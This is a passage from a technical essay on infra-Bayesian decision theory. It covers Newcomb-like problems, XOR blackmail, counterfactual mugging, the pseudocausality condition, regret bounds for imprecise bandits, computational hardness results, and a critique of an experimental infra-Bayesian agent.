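The zero in the second line means no next state has any probability. The post interprets the missing probability as the probability of a logical contradiction. If the predictor is perfect, a world in which it predicted one action and the agent took another cannot exist.

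Because probability can go missing, an episode produces a contribution instead of a distribution, and the definition of a law has to widen. A law now maps each policy to a supracontribution over outcomes. Every strategy μ that is open to Murphy yields a contribution $\mu^\pi$ when the agent follows π, and the law collects them:

$$\Lambda(\pi) = \text{the smallest supracontribution that contains } \{\mu^\pi : \mu \in \mathcal{E}\}$$

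Here $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of Murphy's strategies. The expected loss of π is still the maximum over Λ(π), and the contributions $\mu^\pi$ are enough to find it.

Murphy has no reason to choose a prediction that the agent is certain to contradict. Losses are never negative, and a branch with zero probability adds nothing to the total loss, so he would give up any loss that branch could have caused.

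Kosoy and Appel first got this effect from a device they called "Nirvana". *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation* describes it as giving the agent infinite utility whenever its action differs from the prediction. Murphy wants the agent to do badly, so he never picks a world that leads to this payoff, and the contradictory worlds drop out of the calculation. Kosoy says that missing probability makes Nirvana unnecessary. The two devices differ in strength, which matters when the predictor makes mistakes. Missing probability counts as a loss of zero on one branch, the best value on the loss scale, while an infinite payoff on any branch outweighs all the others.

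Appel later found that Nirvana, the imaginary state of maximum utility, arises from a natural calculation without anyone adding it, although it looks like a trick. The calculation starts with a belief about the whole history of the world that does not treat the agent's choices separately, and converts it in the most obvious way into a belief about what follows from each policy.

### Boxes, termites and a coin

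In Newcomb's problem, box A is transparent and contains $1,000, and box B is opaque. A perfect predictor, Omega, put $1 million in box B if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. The agent can take box B alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). The loss is 0 for leaving with $1 million and 1 for leaving with $1,000. The post does not define a loss for leaving with $1,001,000, because this never happens under a perfect predictor.

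If the agent one-boxes, its loss is 0 whichever choice Murphy has Omega predict. The agent gets $1 million if Omega predicts one-boxing, and it contradicts the prediction if Omega predicts two-boxing, so all the probability disappears. If the agent two-boxes, a prediction of one-boxing also leads to a contradiction and a loss of 0, but a correct prediction leads to $1,000 and a loss of 1. The worst-case loss is therefore 0 for one-boxing and 1 for two-boxing, so the agent one-boxes. The software agent built by Aryal and colleagues also one-boxes when its predictor is accurate enough.

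Evidential decision theory also recommends one-boxing, even with a poor predictor. *Unspecific Evidence and Normative Theories of Decision* (Borchert, 2023) works through a case in which the predictor is right 51% of the time. The agent's expected payoff is 0.51 × $1,000,000 = $510,000 given that it one-boxes, and 0.49 × $1,001,000 + 0.51 × $1,000 = $491,000 given that it two-boxes. Causal decision theory recommends two-boxing because the choice cannot change what is already in box B, so two-boxing is worth exactly $1,000 more whatever probability the agent gives to that box being full.

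Borchert adds a complication involving imprecise beliefs. A long record of Omega's successes supports precise probabilities for its prediction given each choice, but arguably no precise unconditional probabilities for the prediction. Without those unconditional probabilities, the causal formula gives no recommendation. A causal theorist must then rely on a separate principle, dominance, which rules out any option that does worse than another option in every possible state.

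The infra-Bayesian agent also has no precise probability for the prediction, but it one-boxes because the contradictory combinations are excluded from the worst-case calculation, not because of this ignorance. If those combinations kept their ordinary payoffs, box B would be empty in the worst case for either choice. One-boxing would then guarantee nothing and two-boxing would guarantee $1,000, so the worst-case rule would recommend two-boxing.

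In XOR blackmail, an agent's house has a 1% chance of a termite infestation, which would cause $1 million in damage. A blackmailer knows whether there are termites and can predict the agent. He writes a letter stating that exactly one of the following is true (hence "XOR", the logical operation): there are no termites and the agent will pay him $1,000, or there are termites and the agent won't pay. He sends the letter only if the statement is true. The loss, in millions of dollars, is 0 for no expense, 0.001 for paying the blackmailer and 1 for the termite damage.

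If the agent's policy is to pay, the letter arrives whenever there are no termites, and the expected loss is 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01099. If its policy is to refuse, the letter arrives only when there are termites, and the expected loss is 0.01. Termites are equally likely under both policies, but the agent that pays also gives away $1,000 in 99% of cases.

These are the losses when the blackmailer predicts correctly, and Murphy cannot raise them with a wrong prediction. If the agent pays but the blackmailer expected a refusal, there is a 99% chance of no termites, no letter and no loss. In the remaining 1%, the letter arrives and the agent pays, which contradicts the prediction, so this case drops out of the calculation. The expected loss is 0, so Murphy prefers the correct prediction. If the agent refuses but the blackmailer expected payment, the 99% with a letter drops out. The 1%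 with termites and no letter remains and gives a loss of 0.01, the same as under the correct prediction. The agent compares 0.01099 for paying with 0.01 for refusing, and refuses.

Causal theory also recommends refusing, since paying doesn't remove termites. Evidential theory recommends paying because, once the letter has arrived, paying implies that the house has no termites.

In counterfactual mugging, a perfect predictor flips a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it gives the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads, and nothing otherwise. Loss decreases linearly from 1 for losing $100 to 0 for gaining $10,000, so ending with nothing has a loss of 1 − 100/10,100, or about 0.990. A policy of paying has an expected loss of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. A policy of refusing leaves the agent with nothing whichever way the coin lands, so its expected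 loss is about 0.990.

A wrong prediction again doesn't help Murphy. If the agent pays but the predictor predicts a refusal, the heads branch disappears and the tails branch contributes a loss of 0.5 × 0.990 = 0.495, just under the 0.5 from a correct prediction. If the agent refuses but the predictor predicts payment, only the branch with the $10,000 prize remains, and the loss is 0.

Causal and evidential decision theory both recommend refusing, because by the time the agent hears the request, the coin has landed on heads and paying $100 gains the agent nothing. The infra-Bayesian agent still pays, because its update rule keeps the tails branch in the calculation, as it did with the yellow balls in the urn. The agent therefore still compares a loss of 0.5 for paying with a loss of 0.990 for refusing.

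| Agent's policy | Loss if the predictor expects one-boxing or payment | Loss if the predictor expects two-boxing or refusal | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb: one-box | 0 | 0 (contradiction) | 0 |
| Newcomb: two-box | 0 (contradiction) | 1 | 1 |
| Blackmail: pay | 0.01099 | 0 (1% contradiction) | 0.01099 |
| Blackmail: refuse | 0.01 (99% contradiction) | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Mugging: pay | 0.5 | 0.495 (50% contradiction) | 0.5 |
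| Mugging: refuse | 0 (50% contradiction) | 0.990 | 0.990 |

### Evidential theory in disguise?

A reader of *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation* objected that its method for Newcomb's problem amounts to evidential decision theory with zero credence in worlds where Omega errs, and that the Nirvana device obscures this. The reply conceded that the two theories are equivalent on Newcomb's problem, but offered counterfactual mugging as a case where they differ, because an evidential agent updates on the coin flip and ignores the branch that didn't happen. They also differ on XOR blackmail, where the evidential agent pays and the infra-Bayesian agent refuses. Aryal and colleagues say that an evidential agent one-boxes in Newcomb's problem for a different reason than an infra-Bayesian agent does and misrepresents the causal structure, so it can choose wrongly in similar problems.

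Suppose an evidential agent chooses a whole policy before it observes anything. For each policy, it calculates the expected loss given that it follows that policy and that the predictor is right. These losses are 0 and 1 in Newcomb's problem, 0.01099 and 0.01 in the blackmail, and 0.5 and 0.990 in the mugging, so the agent makes the same choices as the infra-Bayesian agent in all three. The good results in these problems therefore come from choosing a policy in advance, as updateless decision theory also requires. Worst-case reasoning is a way to get these results from a hypothesis in which the environment responds only to actions.

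Newcomb's problem is also a weak test of a learning agent. The law for the repeated problem is equivalent to an ordinary environment in which one-boxing produces a full box and two-boxing produces an empty one. An ordinary reinforcement learner that plays many rounds will therefore learn to one-box, as Kosoy acknowledges. Counterfactual mugging is harder for it. A learner that scores each action by what follows in the same round will learn to refuse, because paying costs $100 and refusing costs nothing. Aryal and colleagues cite a more general result from 2021 by James Bell, Linda Linsefors, Caspar Oesterheld and Joar Skalse. They showed that learners which estimate the value of each action can only settle on a policy that still looks best assuming the agent follows it, and that these learners may never reach the optimal policy.

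Kosoy argues for her theory by comparing it with classical reinforcement learning. She considers causal and evidential decision theory too simple to be the main rivals, because both assume that the agent already knows how its world works and has this knowledge in a convenient form. She claims that an infra-Bayesian learner provably reaches the optimal result in repeated Newcomb-like games, provided the game meets one condition.

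### A full box that never appears

The condition fails in a variant of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) uses this variant to illustrate how an agent should treat its observations. The predictor puts $1 million in box B if and only if it predicts that the agent would take only box B on seeing the money there. A policy specifies whether to take box B or both boxes when box B is full and when it is empty, so there are four policies. In the version that *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* analyses, the loss is 0 for $1 million, 0.999 for $1,000 and 1 for nothing.

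Under the optimal policies, the agent takes only box B when it is full. Omega predicts this and fills the box, so the loss is 0. The agent's choice when the box is empty makes no difference, because the box is never empty under these policies.

The infra-Bayesian agent does not reliably choose an optimal policy. The policy "both boxes if B is empty, B alone if it is full" is optimal, but Murphy can have Omega predict "both boxes in either case". Omega then leaves box B empty, and the agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000. The prediction is wrong about what the agent would do with a full box, but the agent never contradicts it because box B is not full. No probability is lost, and the worst-case loss is 0.999. The policy "both boxes in either case" has the same worst-case loss. The two policies that take box B alone when it is empty do slightly worse, because their worst case is getting nothing.

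The agent is therefore indifferent between a policy that would win $1 million and one that wins $1,000. It comes to expect an empty box whichever policy it follows.

Transparency alone does not cause the failure. In another version, Omega leaves box B empty if and only if it predicts that the agent would take both boxes if it saw that box B was empty. The optimal policy is to take box B alone if it is empty and both boxes if it is full. Omega predicts that an agent with this policy would leave the $1,000 behind if box B were empty, so it fills box B, and the agent leaves with $1,001,000. The infra-Bayesian agent chooses this policy because its actions would contradict every wrong prediction that Murphy could select.

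Pseudocausality is the condition that distinguishes the two versions. It requires an optimal policy $\pi^*$ such that, for every policy π,

$$\operatorname{supp}(\nu^\pi) \subseteq C_{\pi^*} \;\Rightarrow\; \pi \text{ is also optimal}$$

The left side of the inclusion is the set of outcomes that have positive probability when the agent follows π and the predictor knows it. The set $C_{\pi^*}$ contains every outcome in which every action is one that $\pi^*$ would have taken after the same observations. In words, a policy is optimal if it differs from $\pi^*$ only in situations that it never meets.

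When Omega reacts to what the agent would do with a full box, the policy "both boxes in either case" violates pseudocausality. Its only possible outcome is that the agent sees an empty box, takes both and gets $1,000. The optimal policy "both boxes if B is empty, B alone if it is full" makes the same choice when the box is empty, and differs only when the box is full, which never happens under the suboptimal policy. The policy "B alone if it is empty, both boxes if it is full" violates the condition in the same way when compared with the other optimal policy, taking B alone in either case. Its only possible outcome is an empty box and no money. The post's other examples all satisfy pseudocausality.

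### What patience and noise can repair

The post's main theorem concerns an agent that faces the same problem over and over and gives each later episode slightly less weight, by a factor γ. Let $M_\nu$ be the hypothesis with the prediction stored in its state, and let $L_\gamma$ be the weighted average loss. If ν satisfies pseudocausality, then

$$\lim_{\gamma \to 1} \left| \min_\pi E_{M_\nu^\pi}[L_\gamma] - \min_\pi E_{\nu^\pi}[L_\gamma] \right| = 0$$

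As the agent becomes more patient, the lowest worst-case loss under its hypothesis approaches the lowest loss achievable in the actual problem. By the same theorem, policies that are optimal under the hypothesis in this limit are also optimal for the actual problem. So a learner that includes $M_\nu$ among its hypotheses, and whose regret becomes small, must eventually refuse the blackmailer and pay the mugger.

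The proof considers an agent that plays $\pi^*$ in every episode. If Murphy chooses a prediction that $\pi^*$ has no chance of contradicting, everything that happens is compatible with $\pi^*$, and pseudocausality ensures that the loss is no higher than the optimum. To cause a higher loss, he must choose a prediction that $\pi^*$ might contradict, and some probability then disappears. Only finitely many of his choices matter, so there is a number *c* below 1 such that each of these episodes leaves at most a fraction *c* of the remaining probability. After *m* of them, at most $c^m$ is left, which also bounds the average loss. If *c* is 0.99, a thousand such episodes leave less than 0.01% of the probability. If Murphy causes only a few, a patient agent's average loss hardly changes.

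The same mechanism makes the full-box problem solvable if Omega is slightly unreliable. Suppose that when the agent would take both boxes on seeing a full box, Omega still fills box B with probability ε, here 1%. The post rescales the losses to 0 for $1,001,000, about 0.001 for $1 million, about 0.999 for $1,000 and 1 for nothing. Murphy again has Omega predict "both boxes in either case".

In a single episode, the noise doesn't help. There is a 99% chance that box B is empty and the agent leaves with $1,000, a loss of 0.999. In the 1% case where the box is full, taking both boxes gives a loss of 0, and taking only box B contradicts the prediction, so that 1% drops out of the expected loss. The expected loss is therefore 0.99 × 0.999, or about 0.989, in both cases.

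Over two episodes, the two policies have different losses. Taking both boxes whether B is empty or full still has an average loss of 0.989. An agent that would take box B alone when it is full loses 1% of its remaining probability in each episode, so Murphy's wrong predictions yield a loss of only 0.99² × 0.999, or about 0.979. Over *n* episodes they yield 0.99ⁿ × 0.999, which is under 0.0001 when *n* is a thousand. Murphy does better by predicting correctly most of the time, and the agent's average loss then approaches 0.001, the loss for winning $1 million each time. With enough episodes, the optimal policy under the hypothesis is to take both boxes if B is empty and B alone if it is full, which is also optimal for the actual problem.

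Under the Nirvana device, the agent needs only one episode. In the noisy example from *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation*, Omega has a small chance of error in either direction, so the agent always has some chance of reaching the situation where it would contradict a wrong prediction. Even a small chance of infinite utility makes the expected utility infinite, so Murphy has to predict correctly from the start. With missing probability instead, the loss falls only in proportion to the chance of a contradiction, so the agent needs many rounds.

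This repair applies to many cases, since real predictors make mistakes, but it depends on the type of mistake. Omega must sometimes show a full box to an agent that would take both. If it erred only by leaving the box empty for agents that deserved a full one, nothing would ever contradict Murphy's wrong prediction, however long the game lasted. The repair also takes longer to have an effect when errors are rare. With a 1% error rate, hundreds of episodes make a large difference, but with a rate of one in a million the agent would need hundreds of thousands.

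### Plans for observations that should never occur

One critic took the full-box failure as proof that the whole construction is circular. The theorist attaches an extreme payoff to the worlds that ought not to count, and the worst-case rule then ignores them. The critic argued that the theorist could have crossed out those worlds directly, so the theorist has built in the answer to Newcomb's problem. Kosoy's argument about learning addresses part of this objection, because crossing out worlds by hand doesn't help a learner find out which game it is playing. But the critic is right that the answer depends on how the theorist represents the predictor. Kosoy responded to the failure itself by saying that agents probably shouldn't be expected to succeed in such a problem.

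Functional decision theorists disagree. They hold that the agent should take only box B when it sees the million, because its disposition to do so is the reason the million is there. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* says that functional decision theory gives the optimal answer in every problem the paper discusses. It presents the infra-Bayesian theory as an approximation to functional decision theory that has the advantage of being precise enough to run as code in a learning agent.

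Kosoy objects that functional decision theory would require a learning agent to stick to a plan even after an observation that has zero probability under its hypothesis. In her view, the agent should instead discard the hypothesis as false and act on its remaining ones. Suppose an agent plans to take both boxes, is sure that Omega is a perfect predictor, and then finds box B full. Omega cannot be a perfect predictor, so the agent no longer has a reason to follow a plan designed for one. Kosoy accepts that agents should often stick to plans made before an observation, as her own agent does with the mugger, but she thinks that sticking to a plan after an observation the hypothesis ruled out makes an agent "too updateless".

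Kosoy's argument is persuasive for an agent that already plans to take both boxes. It is less persuasive for one that plans to take only box B, because that agent's understanding of Omega already leads it to expect a full box, so seeing one gives it no reason to discard that understanding. Some learners can also succeed in the repeated game. An agent that tried whole policies at random would find the million, because Omega would fill the box in every episode in which the current policy takes only box B. Kosoy has dismissed blind trial and error over policies as missing the point, which she takes to be exploiting regularities in the world. She suspects that "a literal impossibility theorem" rules out anything better, but she has not proved one. Her critic expects a good learning agent to solve such problems despite the difficulty.

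The two sides also disagree about which problems are a fair test. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who developed a forerunner of functional decision theory, pointed out that a world could reward agents for choosing the alphabetically first option. Losing there would not be irrational, so every decision theory needs some account of which problems count. Kosoy wants that account to include pseudocausality, because she thinks agents cannot learn without it, though she allows that a weaker condition might be enough. Garrabrant gives more weight to reflective consistency, meaning that an agent continues to endorse its own earlier plans, and would sacrifice Bayesian updating to keep it. Kosoy would sacrifice some reflective consistency and some Bayesian updating. Her position invites suspicion because pseudocausality excludes the one problem on which her theory fails, and her answer depends on the impossibility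 result, which she has not yet proved.

Many philosophers would not regard taking both transparent boxes as a failure. Borchert reports that one-boxers and two-boxers in the original debate typically agree that an agent who can see the money should take both boxes, and that causal and evidential decision theory both imply this. He imagines people with a fetish for taking one box, who nearly always leave with $1 million while everyone else leaves with $1,000. In his view, their wealth doesn't show that they chose rationally. But Kosoy can't use this defence, because her agent hands $100 to the mugger after seeing the coin land on heads, and by the same reasoning that payment would be irrational.

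She has since qualified her position, saying that pseudocausality is not quite the right test of fairness for infra-Bayesian physicalist agents, and that such an agent would take only box B in a straightforward repeated version of the full-box problem.

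## What agents with imprecise beliefs have been shown to learn

The theorem about repeated Newcomb-like problems is only useful if some learner can keep its regret small when its hypotheses are sets of distributions. Kosoy and her co-authors have proved that this is possible for several classes of simple problems, and Aryal and colleagues have tested a small working agent. Most of this work concerns bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, and sees an outcome. The same arms are available every round, and no choice can destroy the agent.

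### Competing with a guarantee

A hypothesis *h* assigns a credal set *h*(*x*) to each arm *x*, much as a law assigns one to each policy. When the agent pulls an arm, nature draws the outcome *y* from some distribution in that arm's set. Nature may pick a different distribution every round and may react to everything that has happened so far. If *h* is true, the agent's regret after *T* rounds is

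$$R_T = E\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} L(x_t, y_t)\right] - T \cdot \min_x \max_{P \in h(x)} E_P[L(x, y)]$$

The subtracted term is the total expected loss the agent could have guaranteed if it had known *h* from the start. A regret bound is a limit on $R_T$ that holds whatever nature does within the constraints of *h*.

Suppose again that the robot has a loss of 1 for each dark frame and 0 for each bright frame. Under one hypothesis, the chance of a dark frame is between 20% and 60% if the robot runs its left motor, and between 30% and 50% if it runs its right motor. The right motor has the better worst case, with at most 500 dark frames per 1,000 rounds on average. The table shows what happens to a robot that always runs the right motor, if the true chances stay fixed.

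| True chance of a dark frame (left, right) | Expected dark frames in 1,000 rounds | Regret against the guarantee | Regret against the better motor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, 50% | 500 | 0 | 300 |
| 60%, 50% | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| 60%, 30% | 300 | −200 | 0 |

In the first row, the robot has no regret by this standard, although the left motor would have spared it 300 dark frames.

Kosoy adopted this standard in her master's thesis, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024). In the abridged journal version, Kosoy (2025) calls it a "weaker notion of regret" and explains that the best arm in hindsight is not well defined in her setting. Nature produces an outcome only for the arm the agent pulls, so there is no fact about what another arm would have produced. The table avoids this problem by fixing both chances in advance. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*,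 give another reason, citing a 2021 result by Tian and colleagues that in problems with several steps, regret against the best action in hindsight can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

The standard becomes stricter when the agent has more precise hypotheses. Several hypotheses can be true at once, and a learner with low regret for all of them must do about as well as the best guarantee given by any true one. If the robot also considers the hypothesis that the chances are always exactly 20% and 50%, and this is true, it must learn to run the left motor. The agent's ability to exploit good luck therefore depends on whether any of its hypotheses describes that luck.

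A second hypothesis, in which the two motors swap ranges, shows how learning works. The robot doesn't know which hypothesis is true, but both guarantee a loss of 0.5 per round, so it can start with the right motor. As long as at most half of the frames are dark, it has no regret and doesn't need to find out which hypothesis is true. If clearly more than half are dark, the original hypothesis is false and the robot should switch to the left motor. An excess of one percentage point takes roughly 10,000 rounds to detect, which means about 100 extra dark frames by then. A smaller excess takes longer to detect but adds fewer dark frames per round. The total regret from failing to detect an excess is therefore around √*T* after *T* rounds. Most of the bounds below grow at this rate, so the average regret per round shrinks toward zero.

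The robot doesn't need a new theory to choose between only two arms. Kosoy notes that existing algorithms for adversarial bandits can handle a limited number of arms. Her own results are for problems with infinitely many arms.

### Traffic lights and beach trips

One of her examples is a city that sets the durations of its traffic lights every day. Residents of one neighbourhood drive to either the beach or the cinema, and other drivers cross both routes. The expected number of leisure trips and the expected amount of crossing traffic are fixed but unknown. The split between beach and cinema can change with the weather, the films showing or the light settings themselves. The loss is the total time drivers spend waiting at red lights.

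A stochastic bandit cannot represent the changing split, because each arm has one fixed distribution. Methods for adversarial bandits with infinitely many arms need the loss to vary smoothly with the arm, but drivers might abruptly change their behaviour when a red light becomes slightly longer. In Kosoy's model, each hypothesis specifies the two fixed totals and leaves the split open, so the city can learn the totals without predicting where people will go on a given day. Her algorithm, IUCB, has a regret of about √*T* here, up to logarithmic factors.

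The proof relies on four main assumptions. Each credal set must contain exactly the distributions whose expected outcome satisfies certain equations. "Leisure trips total 0.8 on average" is therefore an acceptable constraint, but "leisure trips total at most 0.8 on average" is not. The equations must be linear in the hypothesis's unknown parameters. The loss must not change too sharply with the outcome, and it must be concave in the outcome, so that nature can't raise the expected loss by adding noise. Kosoy assumed equations because they made the proof much easier, but she also found that simple examples with inequalities often have poor regret bounds. The robot's ranges are inequalities, so her main theorem doesn't cover them.

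The requirement for equations also means the agent usually has to observe more than its loss. If the loss is the only feedback, an equation either fixes its expected value, as in an ordinary stochastic bandit, or leaves it unconstrained. Kosoy gets around this by recording the loss together with its square, cube and higher powers, so that a hypothesis can relate the average loss to the spread of the losses.

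In *Linear infra-Bayesian Bandits*, a post about the thesis, she describes the work as a toy-model test of whether infra-Bayesian learning requires an impractical amount of data. It passed that test for this class of problems. She also says the algorithm isn't Bayesian in any non-trivial sense, because its bound holds for the least favourable hypothesis in the class and doesn't use a prior. The theorems therefore don't test the part of the theory that averages over hypotheses by prior weight, which the reply to the charge of pessimism relied on.

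### From single choices to episodes

Appel and Kosoy extended the approach to a much wider range of problems. In their framework, an "arm" can be a whole policy for an episode of many steps, and the "outcome" can be everything that happens during the episode. Their example is a household robot that can describe its own movements and the objects it handles with ordinary probabilities, but can only narrow down what people might do. People may also react to what the robot did earlier.

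The method is based on the decision-estimation coefficient, a measure of how hard a class of problems is to learn, which other researchers developed for precise hypotheses. The learner keeps a running estimate of what each action leads to. It then looks for a random mix of actions that has low regret under every hypothesis close to the estimate and produces data that can distinguish the remaining hypotheses from the estimate.

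Appel and Kosoy had to change what "resembling" means, because a set-valued hypothesis can imitate a precise one but not the other way round. If the robot estimates the chance of a dark frame at exactly 40%, the hypothesis "between 30% and 50%" could have produced the same data. But if the estimate is the whole range from 30% to 50%, the hypothesis "exactly 40%" cannot account for all of it. They therefore measure only how far the estimate is from lying inside the hypothesis. They produce the estimates with an algorithm that imitates a prediction market, because simply averaging past outcomes may overrate the agent's prospects in every round.

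For episodes of *H* steps in a world with *S* states and *A* actions, they prove a regret bound of

$$\tilde{O}\left(H\sqrt{S^3 A T}\right)$$

where *T* is the number of episodes and the tilde hides logarithmic factors. The earlier bound, from Tian and colleagues, was $\tilde{O}(H^2 (SAT^2)^{1/3})$. The new one is better once *T* is large enough. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this happens when *T* exceeds $S^7A/H^6$. With 10 states, 2 actions and 10 steps, that is only 20 episodes, but with 100 states it is 200 million. For the linear bandits in Kosoy's thesis, the bound also improves, growing in proportion to the number of unknown parameters instead of its square.

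Appel and Kosoy do not address computing time. Their upper and lower bounds do not match, but they are close enough to determine which classes of problems allow regret to grow as a power of *T* with an exponent below one. Each episode starts afresh, so a disastrous action ruins at most one episode. This setting therefore excludes the irreversible mistakes that make the worst-case rule hardest to defend.

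### Which problems a computer can solve

In her post about the thesis, Kosoy guessed that the linear problem lacked a fast algorithm mainly because nobody had got around to finding one. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives such an algorithm for one version of the problem and proves that several close variants are hard.

In the solvable version, the arms and the outcomes are points in two balls, which can have any number of dimensions. The loss is linear in both, and each hypothesis limits the expected outcome *y* of arm *x* by a set of linear equations:

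$$Cy + Bx + d = 0$$

The learner knows everything except *B*, *C* and *d*. The solutions for each arm form a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent, which must cut through the ball of outcomes and not be close to tangent to it. Near tangency, a tiny error in the equation would greatly change what nature can do. For example, a horizontal line that touches the top of a disc of radius 1 meets it at a single point, but a line 0.005 lower meets it along a segment that extends about 0.1 to each side.

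The learner assumes that nature has as little freedom as the observations allow, but will use that freedom in the worst way. It keeps a region of arm-outcome pairs that it considers possible, which at first contains no outcome for any arm. It pulls one arm for a block of *n* rounds and averages the outcomes. If the average falls outside the region, the learner enlarges the region to include it. Because the constraints are linear, each enlargement also gives the learner information about other arms. Once every arm has some possible outcome, the learner picks the arm with the best worst case within the region. If the average then falls inside the region, it is no worse than that worst case, apart from a small error due to noise. The learner never discovers freedoms that nature doesn't use, but these don't reduce its reward.

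The region needs enlarging only about log *n* times. The blocks in which this happens add at most about *n* each to the regret, and the other blocks together add about *T*/√*n*. Choosing *n* to balance these amounts gives a regret of about $T^{2/3}$. A refined version stops a block as soon as the outcomes have strayed far enough from the region, which lowers the regret to about √*T*. Over a million rounds, that reduces the regret from 10,000 to 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. No learner can improve on √*T* by more than logarithmic factors, because the problem includes ordinary linear bandits, which have the same limit. Kosoy and Pathak say that the AI model GPT-6 Astra found the improvement to √*T*, and that they drafted the appendix proofs with AI models over several rounds of revision. The paper appeared only in October 2026, so other researchers have had little time to check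 it.

Small changes to this version make the problem NP-hard. No one knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

| Arms | Outcomes | Constraints | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | Ball | Linear equations | Polynomial time, regret about √*T* |
| Simplex (a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent) | Ball | Linear equations | Polynomial time, regret about √*T* |
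| Polytope (a shape with flat faces) | Ball | Linear equations | NP-hard |
| Ball | Simplex | Linear equations | NP-hard |
| Ball | Ball | Equations that multiply arm, outcome and hypothesis together | NP-hard |

When the arms form a simplex, the agent only needs to consider the corners, so it can use Exp3, an older algorithm for adversarial bandits. The row in which the outcomes form a simplex is more troubling, because a simplex is the usual way to represent probabilities over a finite list of observations. The solvable case therefore excludes ordinary agents, such as one that observes the world through a digital camera, which has a finite list of possible frames.

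In the hard cases in the table, even an agent that knows the true hypothesis cannot efficiently find the arm with the best guarantee. The difficulty comes from allowing for nature's choice, since choosing from a polytope of arms would be a routine linear program if the equations determined the outcome exactly. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem in which planning with a known hypothesis is easy but learning is still hard. These hardness results concern the worst problems in each class, so some narrower classes may still have fast algorithms.

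### A working agent on small problems

Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner. It handles only problems with finitely many outcomes and no state that carries over between rounds. It stores a belief as a finite list of the corner points of a set, which is enough to calculate worst cases. Their experiments score agents by reward, so higher is better, and measure regret against the best policy for the true world, not against a guarantee.

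In an initial check on four two-armed bandits, the agent was given beliefs with no imprecision, and its choices and regret exactly matched those of an ordinary Bayesian agent.

In the next experiment, each arm's chance of giving a reward of 1 could change every round, staying between 0.3 and 0.7 for arm 1 and between 0.4 and 0.8 for arm 2. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls arm 2, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. At worst, it earns an average of 0.3 less per round than it would have from arm 1, whereas always pulling arm 1 could earn 0.5 less than arm 2. Each classical agent in the comparison was certain of one extreme combination of chances, and one of these beliefs leads the agent to pull arm 1. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also choose arm 2.

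Aryal and colleagues also say that the agent is right to ignore arm 1 even if it keeps giving higher rewards, because an adversary could be setting a trap. But in each round, the experiment fixes each arm's chance of reward before the agent chooses. Under those conditions, the bandit algorithm Exp3 would average a reward of at least about 0.4 in the long run whatever the adversary did, and it would also benefit if arm 1 stayed better. They didn't include Exp3 in their comparison.

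The trap experiment is the only one in which the agent has to learn despite its imprecise beliefs. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a "risky" world, the arm with the 0.7 probability also has a small chance of a reward of −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns ordinary probabilities to which arm is which, but considers the worst case over whether the world is safe or risky. The Bayesian agents assign a prior probability to the world being risky. One kind greedily picks the arm with the higher expected reward. The other uses Thompson sampling, which draws a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acts as if it were true.

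| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Prior probability of a risky world | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 39.6 | 40 |
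| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

When most worlds are risky, the infra-Bayesian agent does as well as a greedy Bayesian with the right prior and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. Its catastrophe rate is 4%, compared with 65% for the greedy Bayesian with the wrong prior. When most worlds are safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret is 99 times that of the greedy Bayesian. The regret figures imply runs of 100 rounds, with 0.4 regret each time the agent pulls the worse arm in a safe world. The infra-Bayesian agent's median of 39.6 therefore means it typically pulled the worse arm 99 times out of 100. It could not learn that the better arm was safe because it almost never tried that arm.

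The comparison also depends heavily on the 1% prior. The figures imply that the trap goes off 1% of the time, which lowers the expected reward of the otherwise better arm by 10 in a risky world. A greedy Bayesian that has learned which arm this is will therefore avoid it whenever the probability of a risky world is above 4%. A Bayesian that started at even odds would have been cautious too, and would have lost a similar amount of reward in safe worlds.

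The Newcomb test used $1 in the transparent box and $10 or nothing in the opaque one. With a predictor of accuracy α, one-boxing pays 10α on average and two-boxing pays 11 − 10α, so one-boxing is better when α is above 0.55. The agent chose the better policy at every accuracy tested, with results averaged over 1,000 episodes. But the program gave the agent the full payoff table and the predictor's accuracy, so the agent had nothing to learn. The test therefore shows that the program correctly evaluates policies when the environment depends on them, but not that the agent could discover such a dependence.

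The paper's title states that infra-Bayesian agents "outperform classical RL for worst-case robustness", which is broader than these experiments support. They show that a worst-case agent can beat Bayesian agents with badly chosen priors on very small problems. The classical agents tested did not include an adversarial-bandit algorithm, a Bayesian agent with a moderately cautious prior, or an agent from robust reinforcement learning, an established field whose agents already plan for the worst case. Aryal and colleagues are more modest in the text, where they call the work a proof of concept and note that their agents' regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

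### Learners that are part of their world

An embedded agent's environment may be more powerful than the agent, and the theorems do cover this important case. They put no limit on nature's computing power, and nature's choice of distribution can depend on which arm the learner has already picked. The guarantee would hold even if the computer under the robot's table ran the robot's program, provided that the frames satisfy at least one of the robot's partial hypotheses.

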